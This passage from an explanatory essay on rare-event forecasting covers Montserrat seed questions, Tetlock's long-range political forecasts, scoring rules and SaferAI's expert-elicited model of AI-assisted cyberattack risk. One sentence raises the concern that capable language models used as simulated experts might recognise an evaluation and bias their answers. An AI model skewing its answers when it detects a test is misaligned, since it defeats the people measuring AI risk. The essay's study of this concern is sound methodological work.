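Aspinall writes that seed questions should closely resemble the quantities of interest. A rare event has too few past cases to ask about, so the questions have to call for the same knowledge and reasoning instead. To test people who will estimate the danger to the Belham Valley, an organiser could ask how far a flow of a given volume travelled at a volcano they have not studied, or how often a dome collapsed after it started growing in a new direction. A question about the cost of a famous evacuation would test a general sense of numbers, which is useful but has little to do with how domes collapse.

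Good seed questions also have answers that nobody can remember or look up. Short-term forecasts about the same system are especially suitable because even the organisers do not know the answers in advance. They also provide the feedback that estimators of rare events usually lack. The 110 Montserrat forecasts would probably have made better seed questions than the ones written in the first weeks. The questions should cover both quiet and violent periods, because someone who predicts a volcano well when it is quiet may do badly when it becomes violent.

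Seed questions are also limited by the size of the probabilities they test. Those with 5% and 95% values show whether an expert's 1-in-20 surprises happen about 1 time in 20, but skill at that level doesn't prove skill with much smaller probabilities. They are therefore most useful for the individual steps of a risk model, where the probabilities are often moderate. In its December 1997 assessment, the Montserrat Volcano Observatory gave a probability of about 1 in 10 for a collapse of 10 million cubic metres towards the Belham Valley within six months, and 1 in 2,000 for a collapse ten times as large. A good record on relevant seed questions is a reason to trust the first figure, but the second needs support from what volcanologists know about how large a dome can grow and how much of it can fall at once.

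## Political forecasts checked after 25 years

The Montserrat panel could check many of its forecasts within months, but long-range forecasts about world politics take decades, so few researchers have tried to check them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later tournaments identified the superforecasters, collected some in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

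### Who forecast what

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each country on that year's list of 21 was to declare itself a nuclear power, and to back this up with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, including secessions from countries such as Canada and Sudan and disputes between neighbours such as Russia and Ukraine.

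Four participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Nine of the 1997 participants counted as experts on borders. The classification relied on participants' own descriptions of their work. The non-specialists were highly educated generalists, not ordinary members of the public.

Three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. India was on only the 1988 list and the other two were on both, so the study counts 5 cases out of 42, a base rate (the share of cases in which the event happened) of 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23%.

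### Expertise helped with weapons but not with borders

The table gives average Brier scores, for which lower is better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Always answering 0% and always answering the base rate are simple rules that are harder to beat. The second rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody knew the base rates in advance.

| Topic and period | Base rate | Always 0% | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Experts |
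|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 10 and 25 years, the proliferation experts clearly beat both rules and the non-specialists. Their average 25-year forecast was 72% for the countries that went nuclear and 9% for those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-specialists, so they did not do better by giving every country a higher probability. When the experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists.

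Experts and non-specialists both predicted border changes better than the simple rules did, but expertise made no difference to accuracy. Experts gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the non-specialists' 41%, and both groups gave an average of 14% to the changes that did not happen.

The statistical test of the experts' advantage compares 126 combinations of country and period, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 times. This overstates the evidence because the combinations are not independent. A country that becomes a nuclear power within five years has also done so within 25, most countries were on both lists, and all the positive cases come from three countries, two of them rivals that tested in the same year. The scoring of near misses affects the result less. Experts gave Iran an average of 52%, and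 by 2022 it had not declared itself a nuclear power. If Tetlock and his colleagues score Iran as though it had, the experts' advantage grows slightly. If they also count Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers, it shrinks from 0.03 to 0.02.

### Why these questions favoured the forecasters

Tetlock and his colleagues chose topics on which they thought long-range forecasters might succeed. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, and the team required a base rate between 5% and 25% over long periods. They concede that any long-range predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

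Nuclear weapons also have known precursors, because a country needs years to build them and the work leaves signs. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce the experts' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could make it abandon the programme. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

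In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, the same team adopts political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. The conditions for building a bomb are much easier to define and list than the many local reasons borders change. Poast's related explanation, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, is that proliferation is so technical that non-specialists overestimate how easily a country can get the bomb.

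Both explanations were proposed after the results were known, so they still need to be tested. Tetlock's team proposes a test for 2024 to 2049 in which some non-specialists would get a checklist of the steps to building a nuclear bomb. If Treisman is right, a checklist should improve their forecasts about nuclear weapons but do little for forecasts about borders.

Poast also doubts that yes-or-no questions fully capture what experts know. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so western Europe's continued peace does not count against his forecast. Probabilities for rare disasters often depend on similar conditions, and a forecaster's record is hard to judge when the forecaster doesn't state them.

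### What the study could not test

The events in this study were uncommon, but not as rare as a reactor meltdown. Participants also could not state a probability between zero and 10%, because the scale had steps of ten percentage points. When some complained, the organisers told them to answer zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. An expert who thought an event had a 4% chance and one who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance would both have answered zero, so the scores cannot show whether either was right.

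The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Proliferation experts gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But their average implied a probability of 0.89 for this outcome, compared with 0.82 for the others, so the result favours the experts by a factor of only 1.09. If a nuclear war had begun in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the others.

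A longer period can turn a rare event into a more common one. If the yearly probability is f and the years are independent, the probability of at least one event in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Most participants who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods, though the proliferation experts came closest to compounding it correctly. Asking about longer periods does not make testing easier, because a researcher who waits 25 years for each answer gets few answers.

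The tournaments that identified the superforecasters left the same gap. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), a reply from the organisers' side to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, explains that question writers aimed for events with a probability between 10% and 90%, because questions with obvious answers would not have separated good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could handle extreme risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer.

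They reply to Taleb that people who want precautions against extreme risks also rely on probabilities, even if they never state them. Without probabilities, they argue, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology. This is a good argument that decisions require judgments about small probabilities, but it does not show that anyone makes those judgments well.

### Brier scores and logarithmic scores

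For a forecast probability f, the Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not. The logarithmic score is

−ln(f) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it does not.

Lower is better for both. Both are also proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is p, someone who states f instead can expect to lose (f − p)² on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score the expected loss is

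p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)).

The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the true probability, while the logarithmic score is sensitive to their ratio. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance gets 0.9998, hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score.

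Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that if the true probability of an event is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero will on average get a better Brier score than any forecast above 2 in 1,000. *The problem with the Brier score* recommends replacing it with scores based on the probability a forecast gave to what happened, such as the logarithmic score. Serafini and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on the purpose, and that the logarithmic score may suit a public alarm system because overconfidence there can lead to deaths.

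They are firmer that a scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Earthquake researchers had ranked some forecasts with a betting game in which forecasters competed for a shared pot. With three or more players, a perfect forecast can score worse on average than one that is too low, if the other players' forecasts are too high. That would be a serious fault in a test of rare-event forecasting, because the organisers want to find out whether forecasts are too high or too low.

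### How many forecasts would expose a bad one?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's tendency to exaggerate small risks is "simply empirically undetectable" from a track record. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

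These figures depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. F may then get a run of surprising outcomes while G gets expected ones. This luck affects every question, including the 99% on which G's rule makes no difference, and it far outweighs G's small disadvantage. The figures are also only orders of magnitude. Restoring the constants that Narayanan and Kapoor drop raises the logarithmic figure to about 2 billion.

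If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. They give the same answer and get the same score whenever the true probability is 1% or more. Their scores can differ only on rarer events, so comparing them takes far fewer forecasts. The following calculation is not in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

G's minimum is m = 0.01. When an event's true probability p is below m, F gains about m − p on G if the event does not happen and loses ln(m / p) if it does. For p = 0.002, F gains 0.008 almost every time but loses 1.6 the 1 time in 500 that the event happens, so its average gain is about 0.005.

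With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and m, the average gain per question is

average of (m − p) − average of p × ln(m / p) = m/2 − m/4 = m/4.

Almost all the variance comes from the few events that happen, and it is approximately

average of p × (ln(m / p))² = m/4.

After N independent questions, F's expected lead is N × m/4, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of N × m/4. On a normal curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations. This requires

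N × m/4 = 1.645² = 2.71, so N = 10.8 / m.

For m = 0.01, N is about 1,080 if every question has a true probability below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the original example, only 1 question in 100 has a probability that low, so F needs 100 times as many questions. The formula becomes 10.8 / m², which gives about 108,000.

With the Brier score, the average gain on the rare questions is m²/3 and the variance is about m³/3, so 10.8 becomes 8.1. The Brier score makes the gain much smaller, but it also reduces the effect of luck.

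| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events for F and G, probabilities from 0 to 1 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same events, probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, all probabilities below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The normal approximation is rough here because the expected number of rare events that happen is only five or six out of 1,080. A direct Poisson calculation gives F a 93% chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score, not 95%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,400 questions.

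Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probabilities are all about one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if G's estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. So "undetectable" is too strong a word for exaggeration in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right about ordinary track records. The superforecasters' tournaments had a little over 400 questions in four years. At that rate, 108,000 questions would take more than 1,000 years, even if the tournaments included the rare events that the organisers avoided.

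### A feasible test of rare-event skill

A practical test would therefore give every forecaster the same questions and concentrate on rare events. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, the organisers would have to select questions by the forecasts and not by the outcomes, for example by keeping those to which every forecaster gives 1% or less. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and another who always guessed 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, their average squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the second forecaster appeared to be better. Journalists also select by outcome when, after a financial crash, they look for people who predicted it.

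Forecasters would also need a scale fine enough to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, which Tetlock's participants did not have. The questions would have to resolve quickly and be largely independent, since one war can redraw several borders at once. Political questions could meet these conditions fairly well. If organisers asked every month whether each of 190 countries would have a successful coup, they would have more than 1,400 answers within eight months, mostly to questions with probabilities well below 1%.

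Earthquake researchers already run tests of this kind by dividing a region into thousands of small cells and comparing rival forecasts for each one. Even with that many cells, the better forecast can be hard to identify. In an example from Serafini and colleagues, one forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a 1 in 1,000 probability of an earthquake, and another gives 1 in 3,000. To favor one forecast with 95% confidence, researchers need earthquakes in more than 12 cells or in fewer than 2. They would see more than 12 only about 21% of the time if the higher forecast were exactly right, and fewer than 2 only about 15% of the time if the lower one were.

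The number of questions a test needs grows in proportion to the rarity of the events. To detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, the organisers would need about 108,000 questions on which the true probability was lower. Only computer models can produce that many forecasts. A feasible test of human forecasters could support probabilities down to perhaps 1 in 1,000, and only for events similar to those in the test.

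## AI-assisted cyberattacks: expert estimates for each step of an attack

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, happen often enough to count, but there is no data on the damage the same criminals would do with AI systems that don't exist yet. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, tried to estimate that damage using the reactor engineers' approach, splitting attacks into parts and asking experts about each part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

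### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The team combined types of attacker, target and method into scenarios, then worked with four cybersecurity specialists to narrow these to nine. They range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state's espionage unit. The team favoured attacks that were common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of that last rule, finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios is weak evidence that it does so for cyberattacks in general.

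For each scenario, the model multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

In a hypothetical example, 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the expected damage rises to about $25 million, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 5. Estimating the factors separately also shows whether AI is adding new attackers, helping existing ones make more attempts, or making each attempt more likely to succeed.

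The team then divided the probability of success into steps, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics from the research organisation MITRE. It included a step only if failure there would stop the whole attack. The probability of success is therefore the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. The team considered mapping every path through one company's network, much as engineers do for a reactor, but decided against it because no single network is typical, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts could not supply so many estimates.

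### Counting the attackers

Before asking about AI, the team estimated a baseline value for each factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. It used police and government reports, figures from security companies, and case studies, and a specialist reviewed each model. The team estimated the number of criminal groups carrying out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies as follows.

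| Assumption | Groups remaining |
|---|---|
| Three large ransomware suppliers have 150 customers each, and five smaller ones have 50 each | 700 |
| About a third of the customers are groups with the right skills and resources | about 200 |
| 40% of those attack companies of this size | 80 |
| 40% of those both lock and steal data | 32 |
| 29% of those get in by the method in the scenario | about 10 |

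With less and more generous shares, the team got a range from 1 to 40.

That range is probably too narrow, because both ends assume 700 customers. The team's sources suggested there were about 80 ransomware suppliers, but the calculation includes only eight. If the other 72 had ten customers each, the total would roughly double. The share of groups that both lock and steal data is also uncertain. Published figures for this and related practices ran from 30% to 96%, and the team chose 40% because that figure came closest to measuring this share.

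As with reactor models, errors like these affect comparisons less than totals. If AI doubles the number of groups, the estimated increase is twofold whether there were initially 10 groups or 20.

### Fifty questions for nine experts

The team used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to connect AI systems to the factors. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each factor, the team chose the more relevant benchmark and ranked five of its tasks by difficulty. It then asked what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

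The ransomware model needed estimates for ten factors at each of five capability levels, which made 50 questions. Two factors were counts, the number of attackers and their attempts per year. Six were the probabilities of getting in, running the attackers' software, gaining wider permissions, spreading through the network, disabling the data and getting paid. The other two were the size of the ransom and the victim's recovery costs.

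The baseline probabilities for the six steps were 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30%, which multiply to about 3.3%. If AI raised each probability by a tenth of its value, the product would rise by 77%. The team did not ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, because those probabilities had little room to rise.

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Each expert gave 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons. After the first round the experts discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, then answered again.

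The experts spent much of the discussion on limits that AI might not remove. Some experts thought the main barrier to becoming a ransomware criminal was acceptance by an established group, which may demand a deposit, rather than technical skill. Others expected newcomers to work alone, although victims may not take threats from an unknown group seriously. The experts also disagreed widely about the last step, getting paid. The benchmarks include nothing like a negotiation, and the experts could not agree whether an AI system that was better at programming would also be better at persuading a company to pay.

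Some experts handled uncertainty better than others. If all of them have the same information, those who disagree most with the group should usually give the widest ranges. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between disagreement and range width, which would be 1 if the two always rose together. It varied between experts from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked a baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for one factor at all five capability levels.

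Unlike the organisers on Montserrat, SaferAI did not test its experts on seed questions, and it gave them equal weight. Most experts in the panels Cooke's team analysed did poorly on such tests, and there is no particular reason to expect nine volunteers to do better on unfamiliar questions about future AI.

### Placing a real AI system on the scale

The questions assume that an AI system that can solve one task can solve all the easier ones, but real systems don't behave this way. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI system that found five of the flaws, numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's difficulty ranking.

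To turn this into a single level, the team added the five ranks and got 113. It then added the ranks from 1 upwards until the next one would take the sum past 113. Since 1 + 2 + ... + 14 = 105, it treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. But the system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, and its other three successes ranked far above 14. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect. It is unclear how well expert estimates based on a system that reliably solves the first 14 tasks would apply to one with such an uneven record.

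### How much did the estimated risk rise?

The team combined the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The results of many runs formed a distribution of possible yearly damage.

The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. "State of the art" meant the best benchmark results as of October 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken. "Saturated" meant AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in the questions. State-of-the-art AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs, and saturated AI raised it further. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

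Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine models, the ransomware model for smaller companies. Language models simulating experts generated estimates for the other eight, and also for this one as a comparison. The human estimates implied much larger increases than the language models' estimates did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

The human estimates also had a long upper tail. The average increase was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. For example, if four equally likely results were 2, 2, 3 and 33 times the baseline, the average would be 10. Someone who read only the average would expect a tenfold increase, although most of the results are a doubling or tripling. The tail grew longer at higher capability levels, which is reasonable because nobody had seen what such AI could do.

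In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, state-of-the-art AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But part of the fall came from how the team turned ranges into averages. For counts and amounts of money, it used the formula

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

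Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert predicts that AI makes no difference and keeps the most likely value at 10, but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls by 26% to 10. If all four main factors fell in this proportion, the expected damage would fall by 70%. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges like this, so the apparent fall is poor evidence that AI hinders spies.

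They describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Would one broad question work better?

Some critics think it would be more accurate to ask experts directly how much damage a particular AI system will cause in a year. An expert who has studied the system knows much more about it than just the hardest puzzle it has solved. Experts estimating total damage can also allow for how criminals and companies will react, which a model that multiplies fixed factors cannot do. If a type of attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will take it up, and if losses keep growing, companies will spend more on defence.

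The critics add that asking experts narrow questions can hide disagreement. If experts agree about every factor but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. The calculated total then reflects the view of whoever designed the formula.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts who hear a broad question may each imagine a different attack, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or just understood the question differently. Splitting the question also shows which factors contribute most to the risk. But the researchers concede that the errors introduced by combining the answers may cancel the advantage of asking narrow questions.

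The biosecurity study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists directly for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI acquired several hypothetical capabilities. An official can learn from these answers that the typical specialist expects such capabilities to increase the risk greatly, but not whether the increase would come from more people attempting an attack or from a higher rate of success.

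The critics are probably right about total damage, at least where the reactions of criminals and companies matter more than the details of each step. SaferAI's approach is more useful to someone deciding which step to defend. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to test the two approaches against each other. Organisers could ask one panel to estimate next year's total ransomware losses and another to estimate the separate factors, then compare both sets of estimates with what happened. SaferAI's researchers would like to ask both kinds of question but say they have lacked the time and money.

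### When one capability helps at every step

Another objection to splitting an attack into steps is that multiplying many probabilities tends to give too low a result. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which covers forecasts of a different AI risk, calls this the "multi-stage fallacy". The error comes from estimating the probability of a later step without taking into account that the earlier ones have succeeded, not from the multiplication itself.

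*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings of a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the paper's authors also developed SaferAI's method, so some of the criticism comes from people with no reason to exaggerate its faults. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that helps a lot with one technical step will probably help with others too.

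Suppose an AI system that has solved a certain benchmark task is used in a two-step attack. An expert thinks the system is equally likely to be weak or strong in real attacks.

| | Weak in real attacks | Strong in real attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 succeeds | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Step 2 succeeds | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Both succeed | 1% | 81% | 41% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 25%, but the true probability is 41%. The gap grows with the number of steps. With six steps like these, multiplying the averages gives 1.6%, while the true probability is about 27%.

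The right calculation is 50% × 82%, because an AI system that succeeds at the first step is probably a strong one. SaferAI asks experts for the probability of each step given that the previous step succeeded. But to answer 82%, an expert has to treat that imagined success as evidence about the AI system. An expert who only pictures the second step will answer 50%.

Murray and colleagues argue that specifying the benchmark level also accounts for some of the correlation. This is true to the extent that benchmark results predict performance in real attacks, but that link was one of the things the experts were least sure about. The simulation preserves another part of the correlation by taking all its values from one expert at a time. If one expert expects AI to be powerful throughout and another expects it to be useless, the simulation doesn't mix the first expert's high values with the second's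 low ones. But it still draws each factor independently within one expert's answers.

The number of attacks and the cost of each attack can also be correlated. Suppose that with weak AI there are 10 successful attacks a year costing $100,000 each, and with strong AI there are 30 costing $300,000 each. If the two cases are equally likely, the yearly damage is either $1 million or $9 million, with an average of $5 million. Drawing the number and the cost independently lowers the average to $4 million and the chance of $9 million in damage from 50% to 25%.

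Estimating the correlations would be laborious. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five factors give 10 pairs and ten give 45. Experts who struggle to estimate one factor are unlikely to know how strongly it correlates with nine others. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the connections may add more uncertainty than it removes, which they see as a reason to keep models small.

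### Missing scenarios and changing defences

Even nine detailed scenarios cover only part of the possible harm, so the workshop participants suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between defences, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release.

The estimates are lower bounds only if the models do not overstate the risk from the scenarios they include, and SaferAI's models may well overstate it. They hold defences constant while attackers gain better AI. They also assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do, even though developers build in safeguards. For example, a model might estimate $100 million in damage from its listed scenarios. If better defences would cut this to $60 million and unlisted scenarios would add $20 million, the true total is $80 million, so the model's estimate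 is too high even though it omits some scenarios.

Murray and colleagues defend the assumption about defences by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is plausible in the short run, especially for small companies, but less so over several years. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders respond to each other during a single attack, which can last for weeks, and change their general practices from month to month. Researchers could model these responses, but they would need even more estimates. They could instead keep the model simple and replace it often, although the participants worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

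The models are also hard to check against what happens. Attackers seldom reveal their failures, and companies often conceal successful attacks. Incident databases usually don't record whether AI played a part, and sources disagree about how much damage an attack caused. The baseline will also become harder to measure, because there may soon be few attacks without AI.

Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI system and measure how much it improves their performance on a security task. They can then compare the result with what the experts predicted for that step, just as regulators compare component failure rates with a reactor model. Such a study cannot test how many criminals will attempt an attack or how a company will react.

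Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. If two models disagree about the total damage but agree on which defence would reduce it most, a company can act on that agreement. This is sensible advice unless the models share an omission. For example, two models that hold defences constant could agree on a ranking that changes as soon as defenders respond.

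### Language models as simulated experts

For the eight scenarios without human estimates, SaferAI used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model. It prompted the model to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. A human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of counts and amounts of money were up to 70% lower, so the totals could differ greatly even though the probabilities were close. If the estimates for the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the human figure. The simulated experts also sometimes expected a smaller effect from a more capable AI system, which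 makes no sense when the more capable system can do everything the other can.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware elicitation with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyberattack study. The simulated panels again came close to the human medians for probabilities and differed more on the number of attackers and attempts. At high capability levels, Opus predicted larger increases, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human answers. Whether simulated experts are more cautious than humans therefore depends on the language model, although SaferAI's comparison might suggest that they always are.

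The repeat also exposed an unclear question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted an estimate of that average payment with AI. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. A model that multiplied this by the share who pay would count that share twice and give $49,500. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every capability level, while Opus's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level. Rerunning a human panel to fix one question would take far more time and money than rerunning a simulated one.

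Agreement with human experts is a weak test when the experts disagree. In an earlier SaferAI study on a similar question, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points. This shows that the model can give answers similar to a human panel's, but not that the model or the panel is right.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore also used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked the simulated experts to predict it from the other systems' scores. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Opus were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other scores. These questions work like the seed questions on Montserrat and have the same weakness, because predicting a test score is not much like predicting what criminals will do. On one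 benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than all the others, which is the kind of extrapolation that estimates of future AI require.

The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow to rely on. Depending on the benchmark, they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Agreement within a panel is no better guide. On the ransomware questions, different simulated specialists running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first, and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of the panel's views. The same specialist running on different language models still differed by 4.4 points. Near-unanimity among five simulated experts may therefore reflect little more than their use of the same language model.

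Jackson and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses AI systems to judge the danger from AI systems of the same kind. The simulated experts may share blind spots with the systems they assess, and more capable ones might recognise an evaluation and bias their answers. Neither problem would show up as disagreement within the panel. In addition, language models are trained on the same reports that human experts read, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

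Despite these objections, researchers can still use simulated experts to find unclear questions and identify which assumptions matter most, at little expense, and people can then check those results. But a total based on simulated experts' estimates needs outside evidence, and one expert's review was the only human check on the AI estimates for eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios.

### Which inputs can experts list?

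Experts know the main types of attacker and target in familiar cyberattacks, the steps an attack requires and the kinds of harm that follow. Police records, security companies and controlled tests can provide evidence about many of these factors, even if the current data are poor. It is reasonable to ask experts narrow questions about them when the probabilities are moderate, and some of the answers can be checked.

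The list becomes less reliable when attackers have choices. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group that was known for both locking and stealing data but increasingly just steals it. A change like this removes a step from the attack and makes even a careful estimate of that step's probability irrelevant. Another known input is the number of people who will take up crime because AI makes it easier, but nobody has a good basis for estimating it.

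Attacks that do not yet happen cause a different problem. If amateurs never attack a certain kind of industrial plant today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the new number directly, without a past rate to start from. AI may also make possible entirely new kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet. Murray and colleagues accept that their method does not work for these and that a different one is needed.

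## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

There is no past rate for human extinction caused by AI, and nobody has a complete list of the steps that might lead to it. From June to October 2022, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters to estimate its probability directly, and tried to make up for the missing evidence with teamwork, months of debate and prizes. Tetlock was one of the organisers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such figures should not guide policy, still considered the tournament the best-run exercise of its kind.

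### Who took part

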